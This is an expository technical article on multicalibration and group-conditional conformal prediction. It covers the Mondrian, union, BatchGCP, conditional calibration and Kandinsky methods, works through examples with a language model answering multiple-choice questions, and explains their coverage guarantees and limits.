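# Multivalid and group-conditional conformal prediction compared with multicalibration

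## Confidence scores, prediction sets and guarantees within groups

Multicalibration and group-conditional conformal prediction are statistical methods for reporting how uncertain a predictive model is. Multicalibration adjusts confidence scores, the probabilities that a model attaches to its answers. Conformal prediction produces prediction sets, which are lists of candidate answers that contain the correct one at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time. The guarantees of the basic versions of both methods hold on average over all cases, so a model can meet them while being badly overconfident in one kind of case and too cautious in another. The group versions aim to make the guarantees hold within each group as well.

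A language model might, for example, answer multiple-choice questions in medicine, law and history, in several languages and with four options per question. The model assigns a probability to each option, and the user sees either the top option with its probability or a set of options. Sometimes the user objects to the answer.

### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if, among cases with confidence p, a fraction p turn out correct. Write f(X) for the confidence attached to the answer to question X, and let Y be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration means

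P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, for every value p that f takes.

The error at level p is Δₚ = E[Y − f(X) | f(X) = p]. A negative Δₚ means overconfidence.

Suppose the model has confidence 0.8 in its answers to 1,000 questions, with these results:

| Subject | Questions | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Law | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| History | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

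The score is perfectly calibrated overall, but someone who asks only medical questions gets a wrong answer 30% of the time, not the 20% the score implies, and someone who asks only history questions gets fewer wrong answers than it implies. In a similar example from *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024), a perfectly calibrated language model could be overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis and underconfident about the capitals of US states.

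Calibration also differs from accuracy. If the model replaced its uniform score of 0.8 with 0.7 for medicine, 0.8 for law and 0.9 for history, the new scores would be calibrated, as the old ones were, so a check of overall calibration would not distinguish the two sets. The new scores would still be better predictions, since the mean squared error falls from 0.160 to 0.152.

### Multicalibration

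*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017, usually cited by its publication year, 2018) introduced the idea of requiring calibration within many groups at once, out of concern for fairness. A lender's algorithm might give every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. The score is calibrated for the community, but members who would have repaid still receive a low score. Calibrating separately for a few protected groups does not help these members, because they are a subgroup of one of those groups.

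Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require calibration on every group in a large collection of possibly overlapping groups, such as all those defined by a combination of four attributes. For a tolerance ε, a score is ε-calibrated on a group if, after setting aside at most a fraction ε of the group, the average true probability among the remaining members with score v is within ε of v, for every v. The score is ε-multicalibrated if this holds for every group in the collection.

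Work on language models has mostly used a version that averages the error over confidence levels. Both Detommaso and colleagues and Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, adopt it. Let g(X) = 1 when question X belongs to group g, and let Δₚ,g be the calibration error at level p among members of g only. Square that error and average it over the confidence levels, in proportion to how often each occurs in the group. The score is ε-multicalibrated if

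P(g(X) = 1) · E[Δ²ₚ,g | g(X) = 1] < ε, for every group g.

In the table, medicine makes up 40% of the questions and has an error of 0.1, so its value is 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004. History has the same value, and law has zero. With ε = 0.001, the model fails on medicine and history.

The factor P(g(X) = 1) makes the definition lenient towards small groups. Suppose 1% of the questions are in Swahili, and the model answers them all with confidence 0.8 but gets only half right. The error is 30 points, but the value is 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009, which passes. The leniency is statistically reasonable, because a small group supplies few cases from which to estimate anything, but a Swahili speaker can't conclude much from the word "multicalibrated" without knowing ε.

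Liu and Wu point out that the problem is trivial if the groups do not overlap, because one can split the data by group and calibrate each part. Overlap makes the problem hard. For example, a medical question in Spanish belongs to two groups, and lowering the confidence of all medical answers may spoil the calibration of the Spanish ones. The standard algorithm corrects one badly calibrated combination of group and confidence level at a time and repeats until none is left.

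### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators in the late 1990s. The most widely used variant is split conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. This variant takes a trained model and calibration data, which are labelled cases not used in training, and has four steps.

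1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is high when candidate answer y fits the model's prediction for x badly. In their tutorial, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use one minus the probability that the model assigns to y.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration cases.
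3. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where α is the permitted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, put every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold into the set.

With n = 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, step 3 gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.82, an option enters the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.18. A new question whose options have probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 therefore gets a set of two options. If the model puts 0.94 on one option, the set contains only that option. If the probabilities are 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20, the set contains all four options, and the user can see that the prediction is very uncertain.

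### Why the coverage guarantee holds

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed pool of exam questions are also exchangeable, although they are not independent.

The new question's score is the score of its correct answer, so nobody can compute it yet. The same fixed formula produces this score and the 19 calibration scores, so all 20 are exchangeable too. Leaving ties aside, the new score is therefore equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the 18 smallest of the 20, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. Whenever this happens, the correct answer is in the set.

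For general n the coverage is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which lies between 1−α and 1−α + 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise it. The "+1" is there because the new case is ranked along with the calibration cases. With ten calibration questions and α = 0.1, the formula picks the tenth smallest score, which gives coverage of 10/11, about 91%. The ninth, although it is 90% of the way through the list, would give only 9/11, about 82%. With fewer than nine questions, the required rank is larger than the number of scores, so by convention the threshold is infinite and every set includes every option.

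This argument does not depend on the quality of the model, so even a very poor model reaches 90% coverage, by producing large sets. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random selections of answers, just big enough to reach the target. Coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of whether the sets are useful.

The guarantee does depend on exchangeability, which is easy to break. If the calibration questions had been in the training data, the model would probably fit them better than new ones, and the threshold would be too low. The guarantee also fails if someone calibrates on English exam questions and then deploys the model to people who write in other languages, or calibrates on first answers and applies the threshold to answers that follow an objection.

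The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new questions. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of coverage across calibration sets. With 19 calibration questions, it is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, so an unlucky draw could easily result in 80% coverage of future questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is about one percentage point. This matters for groups because a calibration set that is large enough overall may contain only a few dozen questions from any one group.

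### Marginal, group-conditional and fully conditional coverage

What split conformal prediction delivers is marginal coverage:

P(correct answer ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(X) is the set for question X and the probability runs over all questions. With the subject shares from the table, coverage of 82% in medicine, 90% in law and 98% in history averages to exactly 90%. Much worse is possible. In an example from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall and for none of the patients under 25.

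Group-conditional coverage requires the target rate within each listed group:

P(correct answer ∈ C(X) | g(X) = 1) ≥ 1 − α, for every group g.

*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) states the coverage target as an equality, so needlessly large sets also count as failures. When the groups are disjoint, running split conformal prediction separately in each one is enough for group-conditional coverage; this is a case of Mondrian conformal prediction. Multivalid coverage, as Jung and colleagues define it, is stronger because the coverage rate must also hold at each threshold value the method uses.

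Fully conditional coverage would mean reaching the target rate on every individual question. Users would like to have this, but in general nobody can provide it without further assumptions, a result Barber and colleagues credit to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). Suppose a method achieved 90% coverage on every input, whatever the distribution of the data. For any input x and any answer y, however absurd, there is a possible second world that matches the real one except that, with some minuscule probability, the input is exactly x and the answer is y. In that world the method must include y in the set for x at least 90% of the time. But calibration data from the two worlds almost always look identical, so the method must behave the same way in the real one. Since y was arbitrary, every answer must be in the set at least 90% of the time. With four options, sets must contain at least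 3.6 options on average, which is no better than ignoring the data and showing all four options nine times out of ten.

The argument requires inputs that never repeat exactly, such as continuous measurements. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if there are only a few possible inputs and each recurs often, giving each input its own threshold is a straightforward way to cover it. In practice, free-text questions are much closer to the case without repeats.

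Someone has to choose the groups, because requiring coverage for every subgroup above a certain size makes the prediction sets very wide. Barber and colleagues prove that, for 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population, no method does essentially better than raising the overall target to 99.5%.

### Which groups can go on the list

Using a group's threshold requires knowing that a new question belongs to the group before the correct answer is available. This is possible for groups defined by subject, language or anything else that a person or program can read off the question, but not for a group such as "questions whose correct answer is option B". Angelopoulos and Bates describe a different procedure for groups defined by the correct answer. A hospital might use it to get 95% coverage both among patients who have cancer and among those who do not.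 The procedure computes one threshold per class and tests each candidate answer against the threshold for its own class, so it never needs to know the true class.

Confidence scores have the same limit. Accuracy is zero among the questions that the model gets wrong, so any positive confidence is overconfidence, and no sensible score could be calibrated on that group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast, made a year ahead, for ten winter days in two cities. The forecast probability of rain is 0.8 per day in one city and 0.2 in the other, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The mayor of the wetter city complains that its two sunny days got a gloomier forecast than equally sunny days in the other city. But a year earlier, nobody could have told those two days from the other eight.

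When the model first answers, nobody knows whether the user will object, so the group "questions that draw an objection" cannot be used to determine the first prediction set. After an objection, membership in that group is known while the correct answer is still unknown. A second set or a revised confidence score can then be based on the group, provided the calibration data also contain objections. The group "questions on which the user objects and is right" cannot be used at either stage, because membership depends on the correct answer.

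## Theory: calibrating each group separately

If one threshold gives 82% coverage in medicine and 98% in history, the obvious remedy is to give each subject its own threshold. Vladimir Vovk, David Lindsay, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alexander Gammerman developed this method in their 2003 paper "Mondrian Confidence Machine". The method is named after the painter Piet Mondrian because it divides the space of cases into cells that do not overlap, like the rectangles in his pictures (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025, *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*).

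### Mondrian conformal prediction

The split version has three steps.

1. Without looking at the calibration data, divide all possible cases into cells, so that every case falls into exactly one.
2. In each cell k, set a threshold by split conformal prediction, using only the cell's own n_k calibration cases.
3. For a new question, find its cell and apply that cell's threshold.

Suppose the calibration data contain 39 medical questions, 19 legal ones and 99 historical ones, and α = 0.1. The thresholds are then the 36th, 18th and 90th smallest scores in the three subjects. If these are 0.93, 0.82 and 0.60, an option needs a probability of at least 0.07 in medicine, 0.18 in law and 0.40 in history. A question whose options have probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 gets a set of three options if it is medical, two if it is legal and one if it is historical. Equalizing coverage therefore makes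 the set sizes differ between subjects, which may matter to people who use the sets to make decisions.

The only new fact the proof needs is that cases within a cell are still exchangeable. Because the full list of n+1 cases, including the new one, is exchangeable, shuffling the members of cell k among their own positions does not change the joint distribution. It also does not change which positions belong to the cell. So, given those positions, every order of the cell's cases is equally likely. The ranking argument for split conformal prediction then applies inside the cell, with n_k in place of n, and coverage in the cell is at least 1−α.

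### Cells that depend on the answer

The same proof works when cells depend on the answer as well as the question. Separate thresholds for patients with and without cancer are the special case in which each possible correct answer has its own cell. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow any function g(x, y) that assigns a cell to each question-answer pair, and test each candidate y against the threshold of cell g(x, y). The correct answer is tested against the threshold of the true cell, so coverage holds in that cell. The thresholds used for wrong candidates affect the size of the set but not its coverage.

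Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, uses separate calibration to control two kinds of error. In a spam filter, calling a legitimate message spam usually does much more harm than calling spam legitimate. With one cell for each type of message, the designer can allow a miss rate of 1% for legitimate messages and 10% for spam.

A rare answer may have too few calibration cases for a finite threshold, in which case it enters every prediction set. Suppose a diagnostic model chooses among 100 conditions, 40 of which have fewer than nine calibration cases each. At 90% coverage, it would list those 40 for every patient, regardless of symptoms.

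### The price of small groups

Each cell now needs at least nine calibration cases of its own at 90% coverage; with fewer, its prediction sets contain every option. In general, a cell with n_k calibration cases must satisfy n_k + 1 ≥ 1/α, so at 95% coverage it needs at least 19.

These minimums buy very little. With exactly nine cases the threshold is simply the largest of nine scores, and 90% is an average over possible calibration draws. For independent draws without ties, the chance that the group's actual coverage falls below 80% is 0.8⁹, about 13%. In an application with fifty such groups, six or seven would probably be that badly off, and nobody could tell which. A binomial bound in Vovk's paper gives the number of cases needed for a stronger promise, that coverage reaches the target in at least 95% of calibration draws:

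| Target coverage | Cases needed for any finite threshold | Cases needed to reach the target in 95% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 14 |
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

One might hope that a cleverer rule could do something useful with eight cases. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, show that the room for this is small. They work with a general loss between 0 and a maximum B that never rises when the set grows. Ordinary coverage is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Their threshold for a group is the smallest one at which

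(sum of the group's calibration losses + B) / (n_k + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B accounts for the new case by assigning it the largest possible loss. If n_k + 1 < B/α, the condition fails even when every calibration loss is zero, and the rule defaults to the largest threshold. A larger B therefore requires more calibration cases. With B = 4 and α = 0.1, a group needs at least 39.

The barrier applies beyond this one rule, to every deterministic rule that uses only the group's own cases and guarantees its target coverage for all exchangeable data. Suppose the target is 90% and the group has eight calibration cases, all so easy that any threshold would include the correct answer. Suppose also that, given these cases, the rule sets a threshold t that excludes some possible scores. If a ninth case whose correct answer scores above t is added and the nine are put in random order, the hard case has a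 1/9 chance of being the new one to predict. When it is, the rule sets the threshold at t based on the eight easy cases and misses the correct answer. The miss rate is therefore at least 1/9, or 11.1%, which exceeds the 10% allowed. So when all eight calibration cases are this easy, the rule must include every possible answer.

If the rule also ignores the order of the calibration cases, and thresholds can take any value in an interval, the same argument works for any eight cases, easy or not, so the rule must always return the largest threshold. This stronger conclusion can fail on a finite grid of thresholds, because the argument only works if there is an unoccupied value on the scale for the ninth case.

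Aldirawi and Guo's barrier applies only to deterministic rules. A randomized rule can avoid it by using the largest of the eight scores as the threshold with probability 0.9 and otherwise showing every option. Without ties, the largest score covers the new case 8/9 of the time, so total coverage is 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1, exactly 90%. This rule is informative nine times out of ten, but two users with the same question may get different sets. Aldirawi and Guo also leave open methods that borrow data from other groups or use outside information, and small groups are a good reason to use such methods.

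Above the barrier, they bound the group's average loss on both sides:

α − E[(B + J)/(n_k + 1)] ≤ average loss in the group ≤ α.

Here J is the largest drop, at any single threshold, in the total loss over the group's cases, including the new one. The expectation averages over possible calibration data for the group. The lower bound also requires losses at the smallest threshold to be high enough that the target is not already met there. For coverage without ties, B and J are both 1, so with 39 cases the miss rate lies between 5% and 10%. Ties weaken the lower bound because they increase J. If a model rounds its probabilities to the nearest 10%, for example, many cases share a score, J becomes large and the lower bound may fall below zero.

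For coverage, when there are no ties, Aldirawi and Guo also give the exact miss rate, ⌊(n_k+1)α⌋/(n_k+1), where the brackets mean rounding down. A group with 18 cases has a miss rate of 1/19, or 5.3%, although the target allows 10%. No deterministic rule that ignores order and is valid for all such data has a smaller worst-case shortfall below the target miss rate.

### When groups overlap

Mondrian calibration assumes that each case belongs to one cell. A Spanish medical question belongs to both "medicine" and "Spanish", and if the two groups have different thresholds, the method does not determine which to use. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu, 2023) describes the standard solution of splitting the groups into their intersections until none overlap. This is valid because each original group is a union of cells, so its coverage is an average of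 the cells' coverages, which are all at least 90%.

But the number of cells doubles with each yes/no attribute, so ten attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. A finite threshold in every cell at 90% coverage requires at least 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 calibration cases, and that is enough only if they are spread perfectly evenly. If 9,216 cases were drawn at random and all cells were equally likely, about 46% of the cells would have fewer than nine cases. Each of the original groups, such as everyone with the first attribute, would still have about 4,600 cases, far more than a finite threshold requires.

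So it is tempting to keep the original groups and pick one of the available thresholds wherever they overlap. Whether this works depends on which one. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of question, and the score of the correct answer is spread uniformly over the range shown:

| Questions | Range of scores | Coverage at threshold 0.45 | Coverage at threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, medical | 0 to 0.5 | 90% | 100% |
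| Spanish, medical | 0 to 0.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Spanish, other | 0 to 1 | 45% | 80% |

With plenty of calibration data, the threshold is 0.45 for medicine and 0.80 for Spanish. The Spanish threshold covers 100% of the easy medical questions in Spanish and 80% of the harder, non-medical ones, so average coverage is (100% + 80%)/2 = 90%. If Spanish medical questions get the medical threshold instead, their coverage drops to 90%, and coverage in Spanish drops to (90% + 80%)/2 = 85%, which is too low.

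### The most cautious threshold

The simplest fix, from Barber and colleagues, is to calibrate each original group on all its own cases and give a new question the largest threshold among the groups it belongs to. When membership depends only on the question, this is the same as taking the union of those groups' prediction sets, because raising the threshold can only add answers.

The proof is short. Pick any group. Its own threshold would cover at least 1−α of its members, by the Mondrian argument. The threshold actually used for each member is at least as high, so each set contains the one that the group's own threshold would have produced. Enlarging a set can't lose the correct answer, so coverage in the group is still at least 1−α. The groups may overlap in any way, and each needs only nine cases of its own at 90%, so ten attributes no longer call for thousands of cases. (The original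 version also handles very large collections of groups. It considers only groups with enough calibration cases and aims at a slightly higher rank to compensate.)

In the example, Spanish medical questions get the threshold 0.80. Spanish coverage is exactly 90%, but medical coverage is (90% + 100%)/2 = 95%, and users with Spanish medical questions see larger sets than they need. Thresholds of 0.45 for all medical questions and 0.90 for the other Spanish ones would give exactly 90% in all three rows. Quantile-regression methods fit all the groups at once to find such a rule. Deng and colleagues note that the most cautious threshold may be too conservative when some kinds of cases are much noisier than others, as they are here. The excess also tends to grow with the number of groups a question belongs to, because the largest of ten estimated thresholds is likely to be too high by chance.

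Prediction sets can reach their target coverage in every group and still fall short overall, even if the groups together include everyone. For example, two groups might each contain 60% of all cases, with 20% in both. If the sets always cover the shared cases and miss 15% of the others, the miss rate is 10% in each group but 12% overall. Aldirawi and Guo point out that adding "all cases" as another group prevents this.

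### Union or direct calibration

Aldirawi and Guo compare the union with direct calibration, which is also valid for overlapping groups. Direct calibration starts from a single family of sets, controlled by one threshold for everyone. An offset, learned from separate data, can make this threshold stricter for some kinds of cases than for others. For each group, the method finds the smallest threshold at which the complete set shown to the user meets the group's target. It then uses the largest of these thresholds for everyone, and validity follows from the same argument about enlarged sets.

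The difference appears when groups depend on the correct answer and the loss gives partial credit for near misses. Suppose a disease has grades 0, 1 and 2, and the loss is the squared distance from the correct grade to the nearest grade in the set, or 4 if the set is empty. One group contains cases with correct grade 0 or 2, and the other contains cases with correct grade 1 or 2. The union method considers only grades 0 and 2 when it calibrates the first group, but the final set may also include grade 1 because of the second group. If the correct grade is 0, adding grade 1 to a set that contains only grade 2 cuts the loss from 4 to 1. The union method doesn't account for this reduction, so it makes its sets larger than necessary.

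Aldirawi and Guo calculate the effect in a model where the three grades are equally common and each enters the set independently. With a target loss of 0.1 in both groups, any union needs at least 2.750 grades per set on average and leaves the first group with a loss of 0.040. A direct construction reaches exactly 0.1 in both groups with an average of 2.675 grades. Its sets are less than 3% smaller, in a model chosen to show the difference, and both methods include nearly all three grades.

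Ordinary coverage has no near misses, so this advantage disappears, and the methods differ only in whether they use several thresholds or one. Without an offset, direct calibration would apply 0.80 to every row of the earlier table and raise medical coverage to 100%, which is further above 90% than the union's 95%. With an offset that makes the medical threshold 0.45 lower than the others, it would reach exactly 90% in every row. Its efficiency therefore depends on how well someone can fit the offset, and fitting it leaves less data for calibration.

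Small groups cause more trouble for direct calibration than for the union method. If one group has too few cases for a finite threshold, direct calibration's common threshold becomes infinite and every user sees every option, whereas under the union method only members of the small group do. Neither method was better in all of Aldirawi and Guo's experiments. For plain coverage with many groups, some of them small, the union method looks like the safer default.

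### Coverage at every individual input

Refining the groups until each one is a single question would require fully conditional coverage, which Vovk proved impossible by building on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman. The consequence is more severe for numerical predictions than for a list of options, because the prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1−α. Angelopoulos and colleagues emphasise that the result holds for every distribution without repeated inputs, however smooth. A method that guaranteed this coverage for every distribution would therefore be useless even on easy data.

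Inputs that never repeat also explain why Barber and colleagues need about 99.5% coverage overall to get 95% in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. Suppose the prediction sets miss 4% of cases. A subgroup containing all the missed cases, plus enough others to make up 10% of the population, has only 60% coverage. To keep every such subgroup at 95%, the total miss rate has to be at most 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. Nobody would list this subgroup in advance, because identifying it requires knowing the outcomes.

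Barber and colleagues express how rich the list of groups can be in terms of its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If almost every collection of 2n+2 points can be split up in all these ways, where n is the number of data points, the same lower bound on set size applies to every method that is valid for all exchangeable data. If the dimension is far below δn/log²n, where δ is the smallest group share that matters, the most cautious thresholds come close to those one would choose knowing the true distribution. A list of 1,000 groups has dimension at most 9, because picking out every subset of ten points would take 1,024 groups. A long list is therefore not an obstacle in itself, although overlap between groups still causes over-coverage.

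Assumptions about the data can also make possible some guarantees that are impossible in general. Vovk mentions that useful sets with coverage at each input exist if the data follow a linear model with Gaussian noise. Lei and Wasserman assume only a degree of smoothness, and their sets approach coverage at each input as the sample grows. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) classes their construction as Mondrian prediction, with calibration inside small regions of the input space. The guarantee within each region holds for any sample size, but extending it to a single input depends on smoothness, which the calibration data cannot confirm.

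Another route replaces groups with weights. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes it as a partial way round the impossibility result. The condition is

E[h(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1−α))] = 0,

where Y is now the correct answer, the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the set contains it, and h is a weight function. Requiring this for every conceivable h would bring the impossibility back, so in practice someone has to fix a limited family of functions first. If h is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition is exact coverage in that group, and the groups are free to overlap.

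## Theory: fitting one threshold rule to overlapping groups

Using the most cautious threshold among a question's groups protects every group, but coverage overshoots the target where groups overlap. Jung and colleagues avoid this by fitting the thresholds of all groups together. Their algorithm BatchGCP, short for "batch group-conditional predictor", writes the threshold for question x as

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ λ_g · g(x),

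where f₀ is any starting rule, g(x) is 1 if x belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, and λ_g is an adjustment for that group. A Spanish medical question gets both the Spanish and the medical adjustment. Twenty overlapping groups can cut the questions into as many as a million cells, but BatchGCP has only twenty numbers to fit.

It chooses the adjustments that minimise the average pinball loss. For a threshold t and a correct answer with score s, this loss is

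L(t, s) = (1−α)(s − t) if s > t, and α(t − s) if s ≤ t.

At α = 0.1, the loss is 0.09 when the threshold is 0.1 too low and 0.01 when it is 0.1 too high. Because of this nine-to-one ratio, the best threshold has nine scores below it for every score above. The average loss is a convex function of the adjustments, so standard software can find the minimum quickly.

### Coverage from a zero derivative

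Suppose the threshold t rises slightly. The loss falls at rate 1−α for cases with scores above t and rises at rate α for cases with scores below it. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

α · P(s ≤ t) − (1−α) · P(s > t) = P(s ≤ t) − (1−α),

which is the coverage minus the target.

Changing λ_g moves the thresholds of the members of g and nobody else's. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to λ_g is therefore

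E[g(X) · (1{s ≤ f(X)} − (1−α))] = P(g(X) = 1) · (coverage in g − (1−α)).

At the minimum, every such derivative is zero, so every listed group has coverage of exactly 1−α. The groups may overlap in any way, because each derivative is taken with respect to one adjustment while the others are held fixed.

The argument requires continuous scores. If 30% of cases share the same score, coverage jumps by 30 percentage points when the threshold reaches that score, and there may be no threshold that gives exactly 90%. Adding a little random noise to the scores removes the problem.

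In the earlier example with three equally common kinds of question, 90% coverage of each kind required a threshold of 0.45 for medical questions and 0.90 for Spanish questions on other subjects. If the list contains "medicine", "Spanish" and "all cases", and f₀ is zero, BatchGCP finds this rule. The adjustments are 0.90 for all cases, −0.45 for medicine and 0 for Spanish.

Leaving "all cases" off the list makes the result worse. The adjustments are then 0.40 for medicine and 0.80 for Spanish, so Spanish medical questions get a threshold of 1.20, which covers all of them. The other two kinds of question get 80% coverage. Medicine and Spanish each still average 90%, as the theorem guarantees, but overall coverage is only 87%.

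### Intersections that nobody listed

Even with "all cases" on the list, the guarantee does not extend to intersections. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question, and the score of the correct answer is spread uniformly over the range shown. With the same three listed groups, BatchGCP produces these thresholds:

| Questions | Range of scores | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
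| English, other | 0 to 0.20 | 0.170 | 85% |
| English, medical | 0 to 0.34 | 0.323 | 95% |
| Spanish, other | 0 to 0.34 | 0.323 | 95% |
| Spanish, medical | 0 to 0.56 | 0.476 | 85% |

The base threshold is 0.170, and membership in each group adds 0.153. Coverage is (95% + 85%)/2 = 90% in medicine, 90% in Spanish and 90% overall. But medical questions in Spanish get only 85% coverage, because they are harder than the two separate adjustments allow for and the additive formula has no term for the combination.

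Listing "Spanish and medical" as a fourth group adds that term and brings all four rows to 90%. Doing the same for every combination of ten attributes would recreate the 1,024 cells of the Mondrian approach. As a compromise, BatchGCP users can add only the intersections that matter most and have enough data.

### Adding the new case to the fit

The derivation so far has used the true distribution. In practice, BatchGCP minimises the loss on a finite calibration set, and coverage of new cases tends to be lower than coverage of the cases used for fitting. Split conformal prediction corrects for this with its "+1", but ordinary quantile regression does not.

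Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, restore it by including the new question in the regression. Their method, conditional calibration, treats each candidate answer y as follows:

1. Compute the score of y for the new question.
2. Add the new question, with this score, to the n calibration cases.
3. Fit the group adjustments to all n+1 cases by minimising pinball loss.
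4. Include y in the prediction set if its score is at or below the fitted threshold for the new question.

With "all cases" as the only group, this gives the same sets as split conformal prediction.

Coverage depends only on the fit that uses the correct answer. In that fit, the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the regression treats all n+1 cases alike. Setting the derivatives to zero ensures that a fraction 1−α of each group's members have scores at or below their thresholds. The new case is equally likely to be any member of its group, so it is covered with probability 1−α.

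There is one complication. The fitted rule usually passes exactly through a few of the scores, where pinball loss has a kink and no derivative. The method treats these cases as covered, which can only raise coverage. With k groups and continuous scores, there are at most k of them, and this leads to the bounds

1−α ≤ coverage in g ≤ 1−α + k / ((n+1) · P(g(X) = 1)).

The denominator is the expected number of group members among the n+1 cases. With 20 groups, coverage for a group with 400 expected members exceeds 1−α by at most five percentage points. The lower bound holds for any distribution, including one with tied scores. A randomised version of the method has coverage of exactly 1−α.

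The guarantee for conditional calibration is an average over possible calibration sets. For BatchGCP, Jung and colleagues prove a stronger kind of guarantee, that coverage is close to the target for most individual calibration sets, but their error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of n. Gibbs and colleagues consider the two results not directly comparable. In their simulations, coverage from plain quantile regression fell noticeably short of the target when the number of adjustments was 5% to 10% of the number of calibration cases. Conditional calibration is safer at such sample sizes, but it needs a new regression for every new case, while BatchGCP fits its rule once.

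### From groups to weight functions

The proof works for any weight function h that the regression can add to the threshold rule, not only for a g that is 0 or 1. It gives the weighted coverage condition stated earlier, up to the same small excess. A finite list of functions, such as polynomials in a patient's age, can therefore replace the list of groups.

When h is never negative, the condition describes coverage in a population where question x is h(x) times as common, up to scaling. Suppose 80% of the calibration questions are in English and 20% in Spanish, but users will ask equal numbers of each. The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for English and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for Spanish. This function is a linear combination of the two group indicators, so a rule fitted to both groups has valid coverage for the new mix, even if nobody knows the mix in advance. However, the relation between questions and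 correct answers has to stay the same within each language.

Guaranteeing coverage under every smooth reweighting of the population requires a family of functions with infinitely many parameters, and the plain regression fails with such a family. With at least n+1 free parameters, the fitted rule can pass through every score exactly, including the score of any candidate answer being tested, so every candidate enters the set.

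Gibbs and colleagues therefore add a penalty R(f) to the pinball loss, which discourages erratic threshold rules. The zero-derivative condition now contains the derivative of the penalty as well, and the guarantee for weight function h becomes

coverage under h ≥ 1 − α − E[derivative of R at the fitted rule in the direction h] / E[h(X)].

The shortfall is largest for weight functions that increase the penalty most when added. Gibbs and colleagues can estimate the shortfall from data, so a user might learn that coverage near a certain age is 86% instead of 90%.

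### Groups that depend on the answer

Conditional calibration and BatchGCP allow overlapping groups but assign them by the question alone. Mondrian prediction can also use the correct answer, but its groups cannot overlap. Bairaktari and colleagues developed Kandinsky conformal prediction, in which groups can overlap and can also depend on the correct answer. They named it after Wassily Kandinsky's paintings of overlapping circles.

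In this method, the threshold depends on both the question and the candidate answer. Suppose a hospital lists the groups "all patients", "over 65" and "has cancer". For a 70-year-old patient, the threshold for the candidate "cancer" includes all three groups' adjustments, while the threshold for "no cancer" includes only the first two. The fitting step is the same as in BatchGCP, because the calibration data contain the correct diagnoses. When the groups are disjoint and cover everyone, the regression separates into one quantile per group, which is Mondrian prediction without the "+1".

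Answer-dependent groups also relax the earlier restriction on using objections. A designer can set a separate threshold for the answer the user proposes, without knowing whether the user is right. If the calibration data contain enough objections, the prediction set will include the user's answer in at least about 90% of the cases where that answer is correct. The set may also include the user's answer in many cases where it is wrong.

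With k groups, the error bound for Kandinsky prediction is

|coverage in g − (1−α)| ≤ [C√(k/n) + k/n + max(α, 1−α) · √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)] / P(g),

where P(g) is the group's share of cases. It holds for all groups at once, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, and C is a constant whose value the theorem leaves open. Under this bound, halving the error takes about four times as much data. Under the fourth-root bound for BatchGCP, it would take sixteen times as much. Bairaktari and colleagues cite a lower bound by Areces and colleagues (2024) which implies that no method can improve on the square-root rate.

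The bound is still loose for small groups. For a group that makes up 10% of 10,000 cases, with δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the last term alone allows an error of 27 percentage points. A second version of the method adds the new case to the regression, as conditional calibration does. Its average error is at most k/((n+1) · P(g)), but it needs a separate regression for every candidate answer to every new question.

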